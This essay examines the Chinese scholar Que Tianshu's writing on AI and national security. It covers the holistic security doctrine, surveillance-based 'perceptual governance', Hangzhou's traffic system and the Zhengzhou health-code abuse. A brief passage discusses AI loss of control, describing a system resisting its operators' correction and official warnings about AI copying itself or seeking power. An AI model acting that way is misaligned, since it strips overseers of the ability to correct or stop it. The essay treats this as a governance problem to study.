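# Que Tianshu on artificial intelligence and China's national security

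## Who Que Tianshu is and what national security means in China

Que Tianshu (阙天舒) is a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. Que writes in Chinese, mostly with co-authors, about how artificial intelligence affects national security, government and relations between great powers. An official doctrine underlies the articles, the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), which Xi Jinping announced in 2014. It extends national security far beyond armies and spies, and foreign readers who don't know it may wonder why a Chinese article about city sensors and smart homes discusses security.

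### Posts and funding

Que holds two posts, according to the author note in *编织的智能* ("Woven Intelligence"; Que and Yan, 2025), a September 2025 article in the journal *Academic Monthly* (学术月刊). The main one is a professorship at the university's institute for China's rule-of-law strategy (中国法治战略研究院). Que also has a part-time research post at Sichuan Police College, in a laboratory for national security risk and "smart policing", meaning police work with data and sensors. The co-author, Yan Shanshan, was then a doctoral student in the Shanghai university's school of government.

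Two grants paid for the work. One is a major research project of the Ministry of Education from 2020 (number 20JZD057), on how China can take an active part in reforming global governance. The other is a 2023 project of the Sichuan laboratory (ZHKFZD2302), on how public opinion changes in the age of AI, what risks follow and how to govern them. Both subjects appear in the article. Near the end, Que and Yan complain that export controls and small clubs of states restrict the right to a say in governing technology. Earlier, they describe systems that gather the public's feelings and opinions from social networks for officials to use. But most of the article is a theoretical argument about people and machines, which a reader would not expect from either project title.

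The grants show that a ministry and a police laboratory thought these subjects worth funding. Since the laboratory also employs Que, the article probably has some readers in policing. The grants don't show that either funder asked for this particular argument, or that any official acted on it. The funding note describes the article only as an interim result of the two projects and doesn't name who led them. The article is written mainly for other academics. It cites John Dewey and draws on actor-network theory, a sociological theory that treats technologies as actors alongside people.

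### From eleven fields to twenty

Xi set out the holistic concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body he chairs. In the official English text of the speech, *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he tells the Party to make national security its "top priority". Officials and scholars have repeated one formula from that meeting ever since. According to Henan University's bilingual explainer, also titled *A Holistic View of National Security*, the formula makes the security of the people the purpose, political security the root and economic security the base, with military, cultural and social security as the safeguards and the promotion of international security as the support.

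The first list had eleven fields. New Tang Dynasty (新唐人), in *國安會以政治為本 洩「黨國」機密* (2014), reported them as political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. The broadcaster is hostile to the Party, but its hostility does not show in the list. Technology and information were therefore included from the beginning. The list has since grown to twenty fields, according to Our China Story's *"A Holistic Approach to National Security" was proposed*, and now includes artificial intelligence and data as separate fields.

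In December 2014 Li Shishi, who headed the legislature's law-drafting commission, presented a draft National Security Law. Li (2015), in *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明*, justified it as a way to carry out the holistic concept, and told legislators that the content of national security had never been so rich or its scope so wide. The July 2015 law requires the state to make core network technology and the data of important sectors "secure and controllable". The Data Security Law of 2021 made the holistic concept the guiding principle for protecting data.

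The security scholar Liu Yuejin gave an early explanation of what makes the concept "holistic". According to Liu (2014), in *非传统的总体国家安全观*, Chinese officials around the turn of the century already had a "new security concept" of mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and cooperation, but it covered only dealings with other states. Their view of national security as a whole stayed traditional. The 2014 concept joined internal with external security and traditional with non-traditional threats, which Liu considers a real intellectual advance.

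Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist who studies China from outside the country, gives a more detached account. In *テクノ・セキュリティ国家としての中国の台頭とその戦略的含意*, a chapter in Japanese, Cheung calls China a "techno-security state", one that prioritises innovation-led technological, defence and security capabilities and tries to maximise security. Cheung sees no great shock behind the turn towards security after Xi took office in 2012. Demands on security policy grow in such a state as its leaders see more threats and as domestic groups that favour more security gain influence. Cheung and Liu could both be right, since the dangers may have become more connected and the people responsible for guarding against them may also have had an interest in saying so.

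The formula leaves a tension between the people and the Party. The State Council Information Office's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) ("China's National Security in the New Era") has one heading on the security of the people as the purpose, followed by another on keeping political security in first place. Political security means above all the Party's rule and the socialist system. Official texts present the two as one interest and give little guidance for when they diverge, although "first place" strongly suggests that political security would take priority. This matters for anyone who studies public opinion with funding from a police laboratory, because the doctrine allows officials to use a system that detects anger in a city either to address the causes of that anger or to silence it.

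Chinese scholars also worry about the breadth of the concept of national security, usually in careful language. The 2025 article *数字时代的国家安全探析* ("Analysis on National Security in the Digital Age") counts platforms' influence on opinion and the private power of digital companies among the problems of digital security. It also warns against a drift towards treating everything digital as a security matter, and points out that deciding what counts as a threat is a political act. In *国家安全系统理论刍议* (2023), Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes treating national security as a complex adaptive system, whose parts keep adjusting to each other, so that a measure in one field affects others. On this view, officials can go wrong by failing to step in where they must, or by pursuing absolute security. Qi's approach is probably the more useful of the two in practice, because it focuses on the links between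 fields instead of adding another field to the list.

### Development and security

The doctrine also requires the state to coordinate development and security (统筹发展和安全). Xi had already said in his 2014 speech that development is the basis of security and security is the condition of development. For AI, this means spreading the technology quickly while limiting its dangers, and Chinese policy visibly attempts both. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", which Cowhig (2026) describes in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The second version of the national AI safety governance framework came out within weeks. Xie (2026), in *中国AI威胁论* ("The 'China AI Threat' Theory"), a comment on a state news site, dates the first version to September 2024 and the third to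 September 2026.

Official writing tends to present the two aims as mutually supportive. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), whose title means "Safeguarding the high-quality development of AI with high-level security", calls AI a "key variable" for national security. Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* uses the phrase "two hands, both strong", but acknowledges that balancing the two is difficult because risks can spiral if innovation outpaces governance, and bad governance can stifle innovation.

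The formula establishes that both things matter, but not how much of one an official should give up for the other. A 2026 article on the AI industry in the new five-year plan period, *“十五五”时期中国人工智能产业的战略矛盾与治理路径*, discusses this problem more openly than most. It describes a trade-off between discouraging innovation and reacting too late to risk. It also describes a strain between the drive for technological self-reliance and the industry's continued dependence on the rest of the world for computing power and basic software.

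Que and Yan are optimistic that officials don't have to choose between development and security, because the same system delivers both. They argue that sensors and data turn security from a static, outside protection into a property of development itself. For example, a bank's monitoring system catches fraud while payments are running, and a smart home's sensors monitor the house while people live in it. This view is consistent with official language. China Daily's *习近平:全面贯彻落实总体国家安全观 开创新时代国家安全工作新局面* (2018) reports a speech that year in which Xi called for "shaping" national security as well as maintaining it, and described shaping as the higher and more forward-looking form.

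Still, the conflict returns in another form. Que and Yan write that technology that collects data on people's movements and health leaves them exposed, makes them feel less safe and provokes resistance. So the monitoring that increases one kind of security reduces another. They propose data rules that limit collection to the minimum, and attention to what people need. These remedies may well help, but they don't remove the trade-off.

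### A foreign chatbot in a government office

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on AI in the magazine *中国网信*. A summary on the financial site Jinrongjie (金融界), *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), sorts the dangers into six kinds: political, cyber, espionage and leaks, technological, social and military. AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June 2026. Chen warns that some of these users process sensitive information with foreign AI products, and that data flows out of the country as a result.

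Suppose an official in a provincial planning office pastes a draft energy plan into an American chatbot to shorten it. The draft has now leaked to a foreign company's servers. If it names sites and suppliers, the leak is also a matter of economic security and perhaps resource security. If the official has installed an AI agent that can control the computer, cyber security is involved too. Chen says outsiders can remotely take over the permissions of open-source agents of this kind, including one that users call "Lobster".

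The example also carries political risks. Chen worries about hostile groups using generative AI to produce rumours and fake recordings cheaply and in bulk, and a genuine draft would be excellent material for a forger. An office that has come to depend on the chatbot can also lose it overnight if the company or the American government cuts off access, a risk that belongs with Chen's complaint about entity lists, technology controls and closed systems. If the short version leaves out a line about safety and the office acts on it, someone has to answer for the mistake. Chen places this under social governance, along with opaque algorithms and corrupted training data. The military field is the only one not involved, unless the plan includes a military base.

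No single remedy solves all of these problems. Banning the foreign chatbot stops the leak but deprives the office of a useful tool. A Chinese model keeps the data in the country and reduces the dependence, but it can omit the line about safety just as easily. This is what coordinating development and security means in daily office work. It is also the best reason to consider the fields together, because an official who thinks only about leaks will pick a remedy that leaves the other problems unsolved.

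A sceptic could reply that the official broke a confidentiality rule, and that the rule was enough. This objection has some merit. According to Jinrongjie's summary, Chen spoke of a large-scale outflow of data, but the summary gives no figure for it, and Chen runs the ministry that gains most from a wide definition of the threat. In the comment on the state news site, Xie objects when Americans treat Chinese progress in AI and robotics as a danger in itself, and insists that normal technological development must not become a security matter without limit. That standard is fair, and if Chinese officials applied it at home, they would have to show a specific risk each time they classed another use of AI as a national security matter.

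### The articles in order

Two articles that Que wrote with Yan address these questions. The earlier one, *科技加速影响下的国家安全治理* ("National Security Governance under Accelerating Technology"), appeared in the fourth issue of *Contemporary World and Socialism* (当代世界与社会主义) for 2023. According to its subtitle, it covers fields of application, the identification of risks and a review of strategies. "Woven Intelligence", published in September 2025, is about governing society. In it, Que and Yan propose "perceptual governance" (可感知治理), which relies on continuous sensing of people and places and is meant to put human needs first.

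When Que and Yan define technology in 2025, they cite their 2023 article in a footnote. They define technology as human knowledge in practical use, the tools and techniques with which people control their environment and adapt to it. A few lines later, they write that machines are no longer merely tools.

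## AI as a tool of national security and a source of risk

In 2020, Que and Zhang Jiteng had already described AI as both a protection for the state and a danger to it in *人工智能时代背景下的国家安全治理* ("National Security Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), published in the journal *国际安全研究*. Its subtitle lists uses, risks and responses, and the 2023 article with Yan keeps that order. In the abstract, they argue that AI and national security act on each other "structurally", so that a state can't have the protection without some of the danger. They call this a paradox of technological security (技术安全悖论).

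### Protection and danger from the same system

The abstract places the uses of AI in traditional security, non-traditional security and the overlap between them. Traditional security mostly means armies and territory, while non-traditional security includes crime, disease and computer networks. A foreign cyberattack on a power grid would fall in the overlap. Que and Zhang Jiteng expect AI to give the state better ways to protect itself in all three areas. They also expect it to behave in ways nobody planned for, which they say creates tensions between the technology's scope and its effectiveness, between its efficiency and its reliability, and between competition and stability.

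A port that uses AI to pick containers for inspection could run into all of these pairs. The software learns to spot smuggled cigarettes, and officials then extend it to terrorism, where it has few past cases to learn from. It checks far more containers than human inspectors could, but a single error is repeated at every port that runs the same software. A neighbouring state notices that the system could also track military cargo and builds its own.

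Que and Zhang Jiteng also identify three possible shocks. As AI spreads through security work, it upsets the existing balance of forces and changes the security landscape, which can damage the stability of competition between states, social order and the stability of the technology in use. They propose a full assessment of AI's benefits and risks. This is a sensible first step, but a ministry that has completed the assessment still has to decide who may switch a system off, and on what evidence.

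The positive half of the argument has since become Party policy. Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* quotes the Party's 2024 Third Plenum, which called for "technological empowerment for national security". The 2020 abstract also describes what AI does as "empowerment" (赋能). The word was common in Chinese writing on technology by then, so the shared wording is not evidence that Que influenced the Party.

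By 2023 the subject had widened. The title of the article with Yan replaces "the age of artificial intelligence" with "accelerating technology" and "choice of paths" with "review of strategies", but keeps the middle step, identifying risks. The new title emphasizes the speed of change. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan (2022) give a good reason to worry about speed in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("How AI Affects Political Security and How to Govern the Risks"). They cite the philosopher of technology David Collingridge, who observed that people can't foresee a technology's social effects early on, and that by the time they see the harm, the technology is so built into the economy that they can hardly control it. Zhang and Xu think AI in politics is still some way from that point. Faster change would leave officials less time before it gets there.

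### Opinion and ideology

Que does not appear to have published a study devoted to ChatGPT-type models. Other Chinese scholars and the government took up the subject quickly. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat*, an article on the rivalry between the United States and China, the chatbot's success made China anxious about falling behind and about the security of its ideology and regime. China then introduced new rules for generative AI.

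The worry about ideology predates ChatGPT, and Zhang and Xu trace it to recommendation algorithms, which pick what a user of a news or video app sees next. The app builds a profile of each user from what they click on. It then supplies more of the same, because such material is cheap and popular, and filters out the rest. People in different "information cocoons" drift apart, while people in the same one push each other to extremes. Official ideology does not easily reach people in these cocoons. Zhang and Xu add that users like violence, sex and sensation, so an algorithm built to please them will bury serious political material even if no one intends it to.

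In China "mainstream ideology" means the Party's ideology, so part of what Zhang and Xu describe is a public that finds official messages dull. That is a problem for the Party's authority, but whether it is also a problem for the country's safety depends on how closely one equates the two, and Zhang and Xu equate them very closely. Their stronger point is about division, since citizens who share no facts will struggle to settle a dispute whatever the official line is.

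In *A Reshaped World?*, written after ChatGPT's release, scholars at Huaqiao University argue that a chatbot can learn its users' way of speaking, their interests and perhaps their identity from what they tell it. Anyone with access to those conversations can profile a whole group and write propaganda to suit it, whereas earlier campaigns sent everybody the same message. The same methods work on individual leaders, with their speeches as the data. Once convincing fakes are common, people can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, so the government loses credibility even when it tells the truth.

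The Huaqiao scholars use the word "discursive" for the underlying power, which belongs to whoever sets a model's algorithms and content preferences. They present Western states as holding this power and China as a target of it. But a Chinese company that trains a model to prefer the Party's view of a subject exercises the same power over its users, and Chinese rules have required something close to that since 2023.

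The evidence for these claims is weaker than the confident writing suggests. Zhang and Xu cite thirty "deepfake" videos that Reuters found during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, and say the videos inflamed nationalists on both sides. By their own description, though, most of the videos showed real protests from 2017 with false captions. Someone may have processed the footage with AI, but writing a false caption doesn't require it. They also cite a 2018 survey by the American company Unisys, in which nearly 19 per cent of Americans said they would not vote in the midterm elections for fear that outsiders would tamper with the voting system. From this they conclude that AI can change political attitudes through the media. But the survey measured fear of tampering, so it can't show that AI changed anyone's opinion. Better evidence would compare people who saw AI-made propaganda with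 people who did not.

### Data, weapons and work

The six effects on the Huaqiao list go beyond opinion. The second concerns data as well as ideology. Officials can leak documents by pasting them into a foreign chatbot, but the Huaqiao scholars also describe a subtler danger. An AI system could combine scattered, non-secret facts about another country's port traffic and movements of key resources into early warning of a military operation. States with weak technology would become permanently transparent to states with strong technology.

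The third effect is a shift of power to the leading countries in AI and to the companies that own the models. The scholars write that these companies may take over services from the state until they "hijack" national power. The fourth effect is military. Models could help drones recognise targets, commanders choose between plans and armies manage their supplies, while fake witnesses and victims could wear down the enemy public's will to fight. The fifth effect is on crime. The scholars report Europol's view that ChatGPT helps people write malicious code who could not otherwise do so.

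The last risk the article discusses is unemployment, for which it cites figures. An OpenAI report of March 2023 found that about 80 per cent of American workers would see some of their tasks affected, and Goldman Sachs estimated that about two thirds of American and European jobs were exposed to some automation. The Huaqiao scholars predict an unforeseeable wave of job losses. That may happen, but these figures don't establish it, because they measure exposure, and a worker whose tasks change may keep the job, lose it or get more done in it.

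The list oddly groups a lost job, a stolen password and a forged speech by a head of state together as "new features of national security". This is defensible, because mass unemployment does threaten social stability. But it is hard to think of a social effect of AI that would not qualify on the same grounds, and a security ministry is poorly suited to some of the remedies, such as retraining workers.

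### Misuse, breakdown and loss of control

A government needs to know whether a danger comes from people who misuse AI, such as fraudsters, or from a system that fails even when used in good faith, because police can act only against misuse.

The 2020 scheme only partly separates deliberate misuse of AI from AI's own failures. Que and Zhang Jiteng sort its three shocks by whether the damage falls between states, in society or in the working of the technology. A fraudster's forged video and a chatbot's mistake would therefore both count as threats to social order if they set off a panic. Que and Zhang still deserve credit for treating the technology's own stability as a separate category, and for saying early on that AI may go beyond what its designers expected.

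Zhang and Xu explain breakdowns better. They describe overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it performs badly on anything else. If officials rely on such a model, a policy can fail because the pattern behind it never existed outside the data. Missing, biased or falsified data cause similar problems. Zhang and Xu also divide the control of information into a human side, where engineers and managers build in their own prejudices and interests, and a technical side, where the algorithm selects content to please users. These sides overlap because the technical problem begins with a company's decision to set the algorithm to earn money from attention, as Zhang and Xu themselves point out.

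The Huaqiao scholars also warn that ChatGPT can malfunction: it can produce nonsense in a serious tone, attach false citations to real details and amplify the prejudices in its training data. But they mix these faults in with hostile acts. For example, they describe bias both as an accident of what the internet contains and as something a powerful state could plant by polluting the data. Accidental bias calls for better training data and testing, while deliberate pollution calls for counter-intelligence.

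Loss of control, in which a system keeps acting against its operators' attempts to correct or stop it, is not a separate category among Zhang and Xu's three political risks or the six effects in the Huaqiao article. The 2020 scheme would have to place it under the stability of the technology, alongside ordinary faults. It fits poorly there because engineers can usually repair a fault once they notice it, whereas a system that resists correction needs limits on what it can access before anyone knows whether it will resist.

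Chinese specialists have since begun to separate these problems. In March 2026, after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a report on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal networks and other non-state groups. It treats prevention at home and cooperation abroad as separate tasks. Official guidance has covered loss of control since 2024, when the first version of the national AI safety governance framework included a warning that AI might one day escape human control, for example by copying itself or seeking power. The second version, in 2025, made preventing loss of control a stated principle.

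### Which dangers come first

Que and Zhang Jiteng list their three shocks, but the abstract does not rank them by likelihood or severity. A planner with money for only one programme could not tell from it which shock to address first.

The Huaqiao scholars come closer to a ranking by picturing the fields of national security as a network. Political, economic and military security are at the centre, where AI creates many new issues. Cyber, nuclear and homeland security are further out because AI mainly strengthens what already exists there, and the remaining fields are at the edge. This orders the fields by how closely AI is tied to them rather than by how much harm it could do. Nuclear security is in the middle ring, although a mistake there could kill more people than anything in the centre.

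Qi Haotian's *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism", 2025) offers a better way to assess AI risks. Qi grades them by how serious they are and how easily people can identify them. Military uses, critical infrastructure and sensitive data rank high in seriousness, while commercial and social services rank lower. Technical faults are comparatively easy to identify, but complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are hard. Qi uses the two scales to sort relations between countries into four types: regulation and control, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious separation. Qi adds that actors disagree about how serious a risk is, which makes some more willing than others to cooperate or take precautions.

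Qi designed the scales for international relations, but they would also improve the 2020 list, because threats to national security can need very different responses. A fault in a weapon's targeting software is serious and fairly easy to identify, so testing is the obvious response. The slow erosion of trust in news is hard to identify, and an official who waits for proof may act too late.

*人工智能发展的系统性风险治理* ("Systemic Risk Governance for AI Development"), a 2024 article, makes the more radical argument that sorting risks into types is itself a mistake. Starting from the holistic national security concept, it argues that regulating by type gives officials no common measure for comparing dangers and separates public safety from national security. The article proposes treating each danger as a "node" in a connected system. If hospitals, banks and police all rent the same model, for instance,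 the supplier is the node, and a fault there spreads to all three however the risk is classified.

This objection to the 2020 scheme is fairly strong, but regulators still need categories of risk. Whoever writes the rule for hospitals, for example, needs to know about medical errors in particular. Regulators could grade risks by seriousness and map the connections between them while keeping Que's categories.

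### From explaining to acting

Li Yan (2024), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, divides the subject differently in *人工智能与国家安全* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security"), into two tasks. The first is to explain why and how AI bears on national security, which Li calls the question of a "sense of security". The second, "securitization", is to protect national security in practice by designing and controlling a process that ends in the capacity to act. Western scholars of international relations generally use "securitization" for the political act of declaring something a threat to justify exceptional measures. Li's abstract uses the term without any note of warning, for the practical work that follows the explanation.

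Li thinks that practice has moved ahead of research, which still lacks a framework that officials could use. The 2020 article mostly explains the connection between AI and security, and does so well. Its proposed assessment would complete that explanation, but officials would also need trained people, legal powers and a procedure to follow when something goes wrong.

Zhang and Xu also propose a staged response to foreign manipulation of opinion. The state would first expose false stories before first impressions settle, then present facts that reveal a hostile outlet's double standards, and finally compete over how the public interprets events. They would require platforms to tell users in simple language what data is collected and to let users change what the algorithm shows. They also want the state to audit algorithms, check data quality and punish companies that break the rules. The audits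 and user controls would help against bias and bad data, whoever caused them. Competing over interpretation is riskier, because the office that corrects foreign lies can use the same staff and software to bury a true but embarrassing report.

Chinese authorities have adopted several such practical measures. The interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and require a security assessment for those able to shape public opinion or mobilise society. Since September 2025, a further regulation has required providers to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a hidden mark in the file's data and, in many cases, a visible one. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, with a new article on AI that provides for both state support for research and computing power and stronger risk monitoring and safety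 supervision.

The labelling rule works well for honest companies and helps readers who would otherwise mistake a synthetic picture for a photograph. It does not prevent misuse by a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang, which will not label its forgeries, and it does nothing about breakdowns such as a model giving an official bad advice.

The state depends on testing for that last problem, and testing is still immature. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, writes in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance") that AI systems are harder to test than conventional networks and data, that defences are still exploratory, and that older management methods fit AI systems badly. A regulator can already order a security assessment, but the reliability of a pass depends on tests that the institute's specialists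 consider unfinished.

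## Government by data and algorithms

AI also changes how officials govern at home, from traffic to policing. Que and Lü Junyan apparently addressed this in a 2021 article on the validity and limits of "computational governance" (计算式治理), meaning government that relies on data and algorithms. After the 2023 article on national security, Que and Yan returned to everyday government in 2025 with work on perceptual governance.

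States counted their subjects long before they had computers. Chen Mingming (2023), in *数字化治理* ("Digital Governance"), mentions that records of births, deaths and marriages, which Europeans had kept irregularly and unofficially, became compulsory from 1597. This was partly because armies needed to know how many men they could call up. States now also use software that learns from data. Meng Tianguang and Wu Peilin (2024), in *算法政治* ("Algorithmic Politics"), describe such software as more autonomous than older administrative tools and much more opaque.

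Peng Bo (2020), in *技术治理的限度及其转型* ("The Limits of Technical Governance and Its Transformation"), traces the limits of this kind of government more to the bureaucracy than to the software. Better data and finer management make officials more effective at small problems they can diagnose and treat, which they already handled fairly well. They help much less with large-scale prevention, because technology can't by itself repair the weaknesses of administrative bodies. A sensor can find a burst pipe, for instance, but preventing a flood may require four agencies to spend money before anything has happened. Que and Yan hope for this kind of prevention, since they expect technology to move government from reacting to predicting.

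### Machines that sense

Que and Yan divide the history of people and machines into three stages. Before the 1980s, sensors were large industrial devices that took measurements such as temperature and pressure, and people or outside systems had to process the readings afterwards. From the 1980s until about 2012, sensors shrank, used less power and gained built-in computing and communications, which let cities measure pollution more precisely, for example. Since 2012, deep learning and computer vision have let machines recognise what they record and predict what may come next. Que and Yan call this stage "human-machine fusion" (人机融合), and they imagine a more distant future in which technology becomes part of how a person thinks and acts.

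This is a reasonable history of hardware and software, and 2012 is a sensible date because a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin that year. The claims about government are weaker. Que and Yan credit the third stage with greater public participation in their table, but two pages later they list falling participation among the problems technology brings. Both could be true if more people send complaints through an app while fewer take part in making decisions, but Que and Yan don't draw that distinction.

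They then use actor-network theory to explain how technology enters government through a four-step process called "translation" (转译). First, someone defines a problem, in this case that cities have become too complex for the old methods, and presents technology as the answer. Second, each party finds a reason to join: officials want better decisions, companies want sales and the public wants fewer traffic jams. Third, the parties take on roles in the network. Fourth, they act together.

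Que and Yan distrust the motive for governing this way. They write that societies fear uncertainty, and that this fear encourages a "managerialism" in which officials treat anything unpredictable as a fault to remove, first in the environment and later in people's behaviour. Officials come to regard human judgement as error-prone and if-then rules as dependable. This is one of the best passages in the article, and its criticism also applies to much of what Que and Yan go on to recommend.

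Que and Yan also have trouble deciding what kind of actor technology is. They write that it matters as much as people do but is not fully their equal. These statements are compatible if the first is about technology's effects and the second is about its standing. A traffic light can change a driver's journey as much as a police officer can, but it has no interests and nobody owes it anything. Actor-network theorists treat people and things alike mainly as a method, so that they can describe what happens without deciding in advance who counts. Que and Yan reasonably object that this method hides unequal power and conflicts of interest, and makes marginal groups harder to hear.

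But they go beyond the modest reading when they give technology "subjective agency" (主观能动性) and describe it as a holder of power similar to human beings. Treating technology as an actor makes it easier for officials to blame it for their decisions. Meng and Wu warn that governments may refuse to answer for a decision by saying that nobody can explain the algorithm, or may pass the responsibility to the company that supplied it. A theory of government by algorithm needs to keep a named person answerable for such decisions.

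### Four problems, and one missing

The first of the four problems in the 2025 article is that officials come to depend on automated systems to make decisions, so their own experience and feel for a situation lose influence. The second is that social ties weaken as messaging and remote work replace some face-to-face contact, make trust harder to build and leave people tired and overloaded. The third is that city safety systems apply uniform standards to neighbourhoods that differ, so some residents resent a system that suits others well. The fourth is that people absorbed in their own digital worlds lose interest in public affairs, which leaves public decisions without broad support.

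Only the first and third of these come mainly from government systems. Phones and social media would strain friendships even in a city without sensors. The argument about participation also has an odd step. Que and Yan list carefully protecting one's personal data, along with polishing one's online image, among the private concerns that draw people away from public life, but their own safeguards depend on citizens who care what happens to their data.

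Meng and Wu suggest a more direct reason why participation might fall. Automated decisions are instant, which shortens the old administrative procedure, and predictive systems direct public resources on grounds that people can hardly follow. Consultation, debate and expert review can be skipped as a result. On their account, citizens may have fewer opportunities to give their views even if they are as interested as ever.

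Accountability is not among the four risks. In *算法行政* ("Algorithmic Administration"), a review of the research, Liu Te, Zheng Yueping and Cao Mengbing (2024) include it among the main risks, along with opacity, dependence on technology, discrimination and the difficulty of fitting algorithms into existing institutions. Que and Yan mention biased algorithms only briefly, as something the government will have to regulate. Accountability and bias would probably matter much more than digital fatigue to someone wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system.

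### How perceptual governance would work

Que and Yan propose three mechanisms, the first of which produces knowledge. Officials combine data from physical and virtual spaces, both public and private. Three-dimensional city models track buildings and infrastructure, connected devices track the environment and people's movements, and social networks provide data on opinions and feelings. Machine-learning software then looks for relationships in the data. Planners can also build a "digital twin", a working simulation of a real place, and use it to test policies or emergency scenarios. Que and Yan say a digital twin for the Beijing Winter Olympics improved risk prediction, but they don't say by how much.

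The second mechanism balances the needs of individuals and society. Sensors and "affective computing", software that infers emotion, detect small changes in how groups behave and feel. Officials compare these changes with traffic, spending and the intensity of online discussion to find conflicts early, act on them, and monitor the response. Chen is more wary of this kind of monitoring, and finds that digital supervision in some areas leaves people less room to act for themselves and lowers trust in them. Chen also finds that some departments treat digital government as a formality and care little about results.

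Under the third mechanism, government, companies, citizens and technology continuously adjust to each other. The government opens its data and sets basic rules, companies build models, and citizens' reactions help improve the models. A pollution system, for example, would combine sensor readings, factories' emission logs and residents' health reports. A surge of complaints would move a subject up the policy agenda. In a typhoon, the same network would coordinate official supplies, company logistics and neighbours' offers of help.

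The typhoon example is persuasive because everyone involved wants much the same thing. Pollution is a harder case, since a factory that keeps its own emission log has a reason to understate its emissions, and residents who file many complaints may get cleaner air than sicker people who file none. Cooperation of this sort is also less advanced than the proposal needs. Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* ("Public Governance of Algorithmic Bias"), conclude that government, business and society have all tried to deal with biased algorithms, but their efforts have been limited in breadth, depth and staying power.

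### Hangzhou's traffic lights

Hangzhou's City Brain, which Alibaba developed with the city government, is the most concrete example in the 2025 article. Que and Yan say that it analyses a network of 250 million linked points to work out how congestion spreads, adjusts the signals at 1,300 junctions in real time, and has cut ambulance journey times by 50 per cent. They cite no source for these numbers.

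Meng and Wu also list smoother city traffic as a benefit of algorithmic government, citing a 2020 case study of the City Brain by Ben Qingsong and Peng Xiaobing. That lends some support to the general claim, but not to the figure of 50 per cent. To judge that figure, we would need to know whether it covers all 1,300 junctions or only some test routes, and whether timing starts at the emergency call or when the ambulance moves. A before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because new metro lines and limits on driving also affect traffic. It would be better to compare similar routes with and without signal priority over the same months.

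Que and Yan write that the system found the best solution between individual travel and public rescue, and that algorithms can replace either-or choices by finding a "Pareto optimum". Even if the number is right, it doesn't show this. In economics, an arrangement is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. A city usually has many such arrangements. One may give ambulances absolute priority and another may barely delay other drivers, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Somebody still has to decide how long the other drivers should wait. That decision is easy in this case because most people will accept two minutes at a red light to save a life, not because of the algorithm.

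### Who gains power

Que and Yan expect power to shift unevenly. Government loses some power because it relies on technical analysis for part of its decisions, but its duty to supervise grows. Companies that control data gain a great deal, including influence over how officials allocate public resources. Citizens gain a little by supplying data, giving feedback and running more of their neighbourhoods' affairs, although they still struggle to get information and be heard. Technology becomes the fourth holder of power, since algorithms help decide what people see and who receives resources first.

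The entry for companies seems right. Meng and Wu describe governments that buy systems they had little part in designing and then can't explain them when they go wrong. A government that builds its own system learns more and controls it better, but governments often lack the staff and money to do so.

Their account of government and citizens is quite different. They say that officials gain new powers to learn about, score and rank people, while ordinary individuals become more passive. Someone who refuses to be recorded as data may lose access to public services. Within the state, power moves towards the departments that run the systems and away from lower offices that used to know things their superiors did not. Hu Dengfeng, Wu Hao and Wang Jiayi (2025), in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究* ("Adaptive Governance by Government in the Age of AI"), argue that China has absorbed technology into its system of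 government, and warn of a "technological Leviathan".

Meng and Wu have the stronger argument. A government office can depend heavily on its supplier even as the state as a whole gains far more information about its citizens than it had before. Counting the supply of data as a gain in citizens' power is also generous, since a person whose phone transmits its location hasn't made any decision by doing so.

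### The health code

During the pandemic, Chinese residents had to show a coloured code on their phones to travel or enter buildings. A green code let the holder through, while a red one could mean quarantine. Que and Yan praise the system because officials changed the rules for red and yellow codes as the epidemic changed. In their view, this protected the basic right to travel while precisely controlling people who posed a risk.

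Events in Henan province in 2022 are strong evidence against this. Several rural banks had stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, and in June depositors who travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red. Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities later reported that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority. Of these, 871 were outside the city and had only scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them. The authorities punished five officials.

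One case doesn't prove that the code failed as a public health measure. The state recognised and punished the abuse, as Que and Yan could point out, but only after the depositors' complaints had become a national scandal. Nothing in the code stopped an official from marking bank customers as if they were infected. Every checkpoint then enforced that decision, so the precision that Que and Yan admire made the abuse more effective.

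Their safeguard of collecting as little data as possible would not have helped much either, because the state can misuse even a small amount. They take it from Jiangsu province's data regulations, which also encourage removing identifying details. In Zhengzhou the officials needed little more than a list of depositors and control of the colours.

In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, a legal study of digital regulation, Zhang Qingbo (2025) proposes rules that address the problem more directly. Officials should share data only for the specific purpose for which they collected it. Automated systems should inform people of their rights and let them object during the procedure, and people should be able to refuse a purely automated decision. A depositor with these rights could at least have demanded a reason for the red code and a human review. Officials willing to abuse the code might have ignored the objection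 too, but doing so would have left a record.

The minimum-data rule also conflicts with the rest of the proposal. The minimum depends on the purpose, and the first mechanism of perceptual governance aims at complete awareness of every detail and change, which makes almost all data necessary. The rule would have an effect only if Que and Yan gave the system narrower purposes, such as getting ambulances to hospital.

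### Paradoxes of algorithmic government

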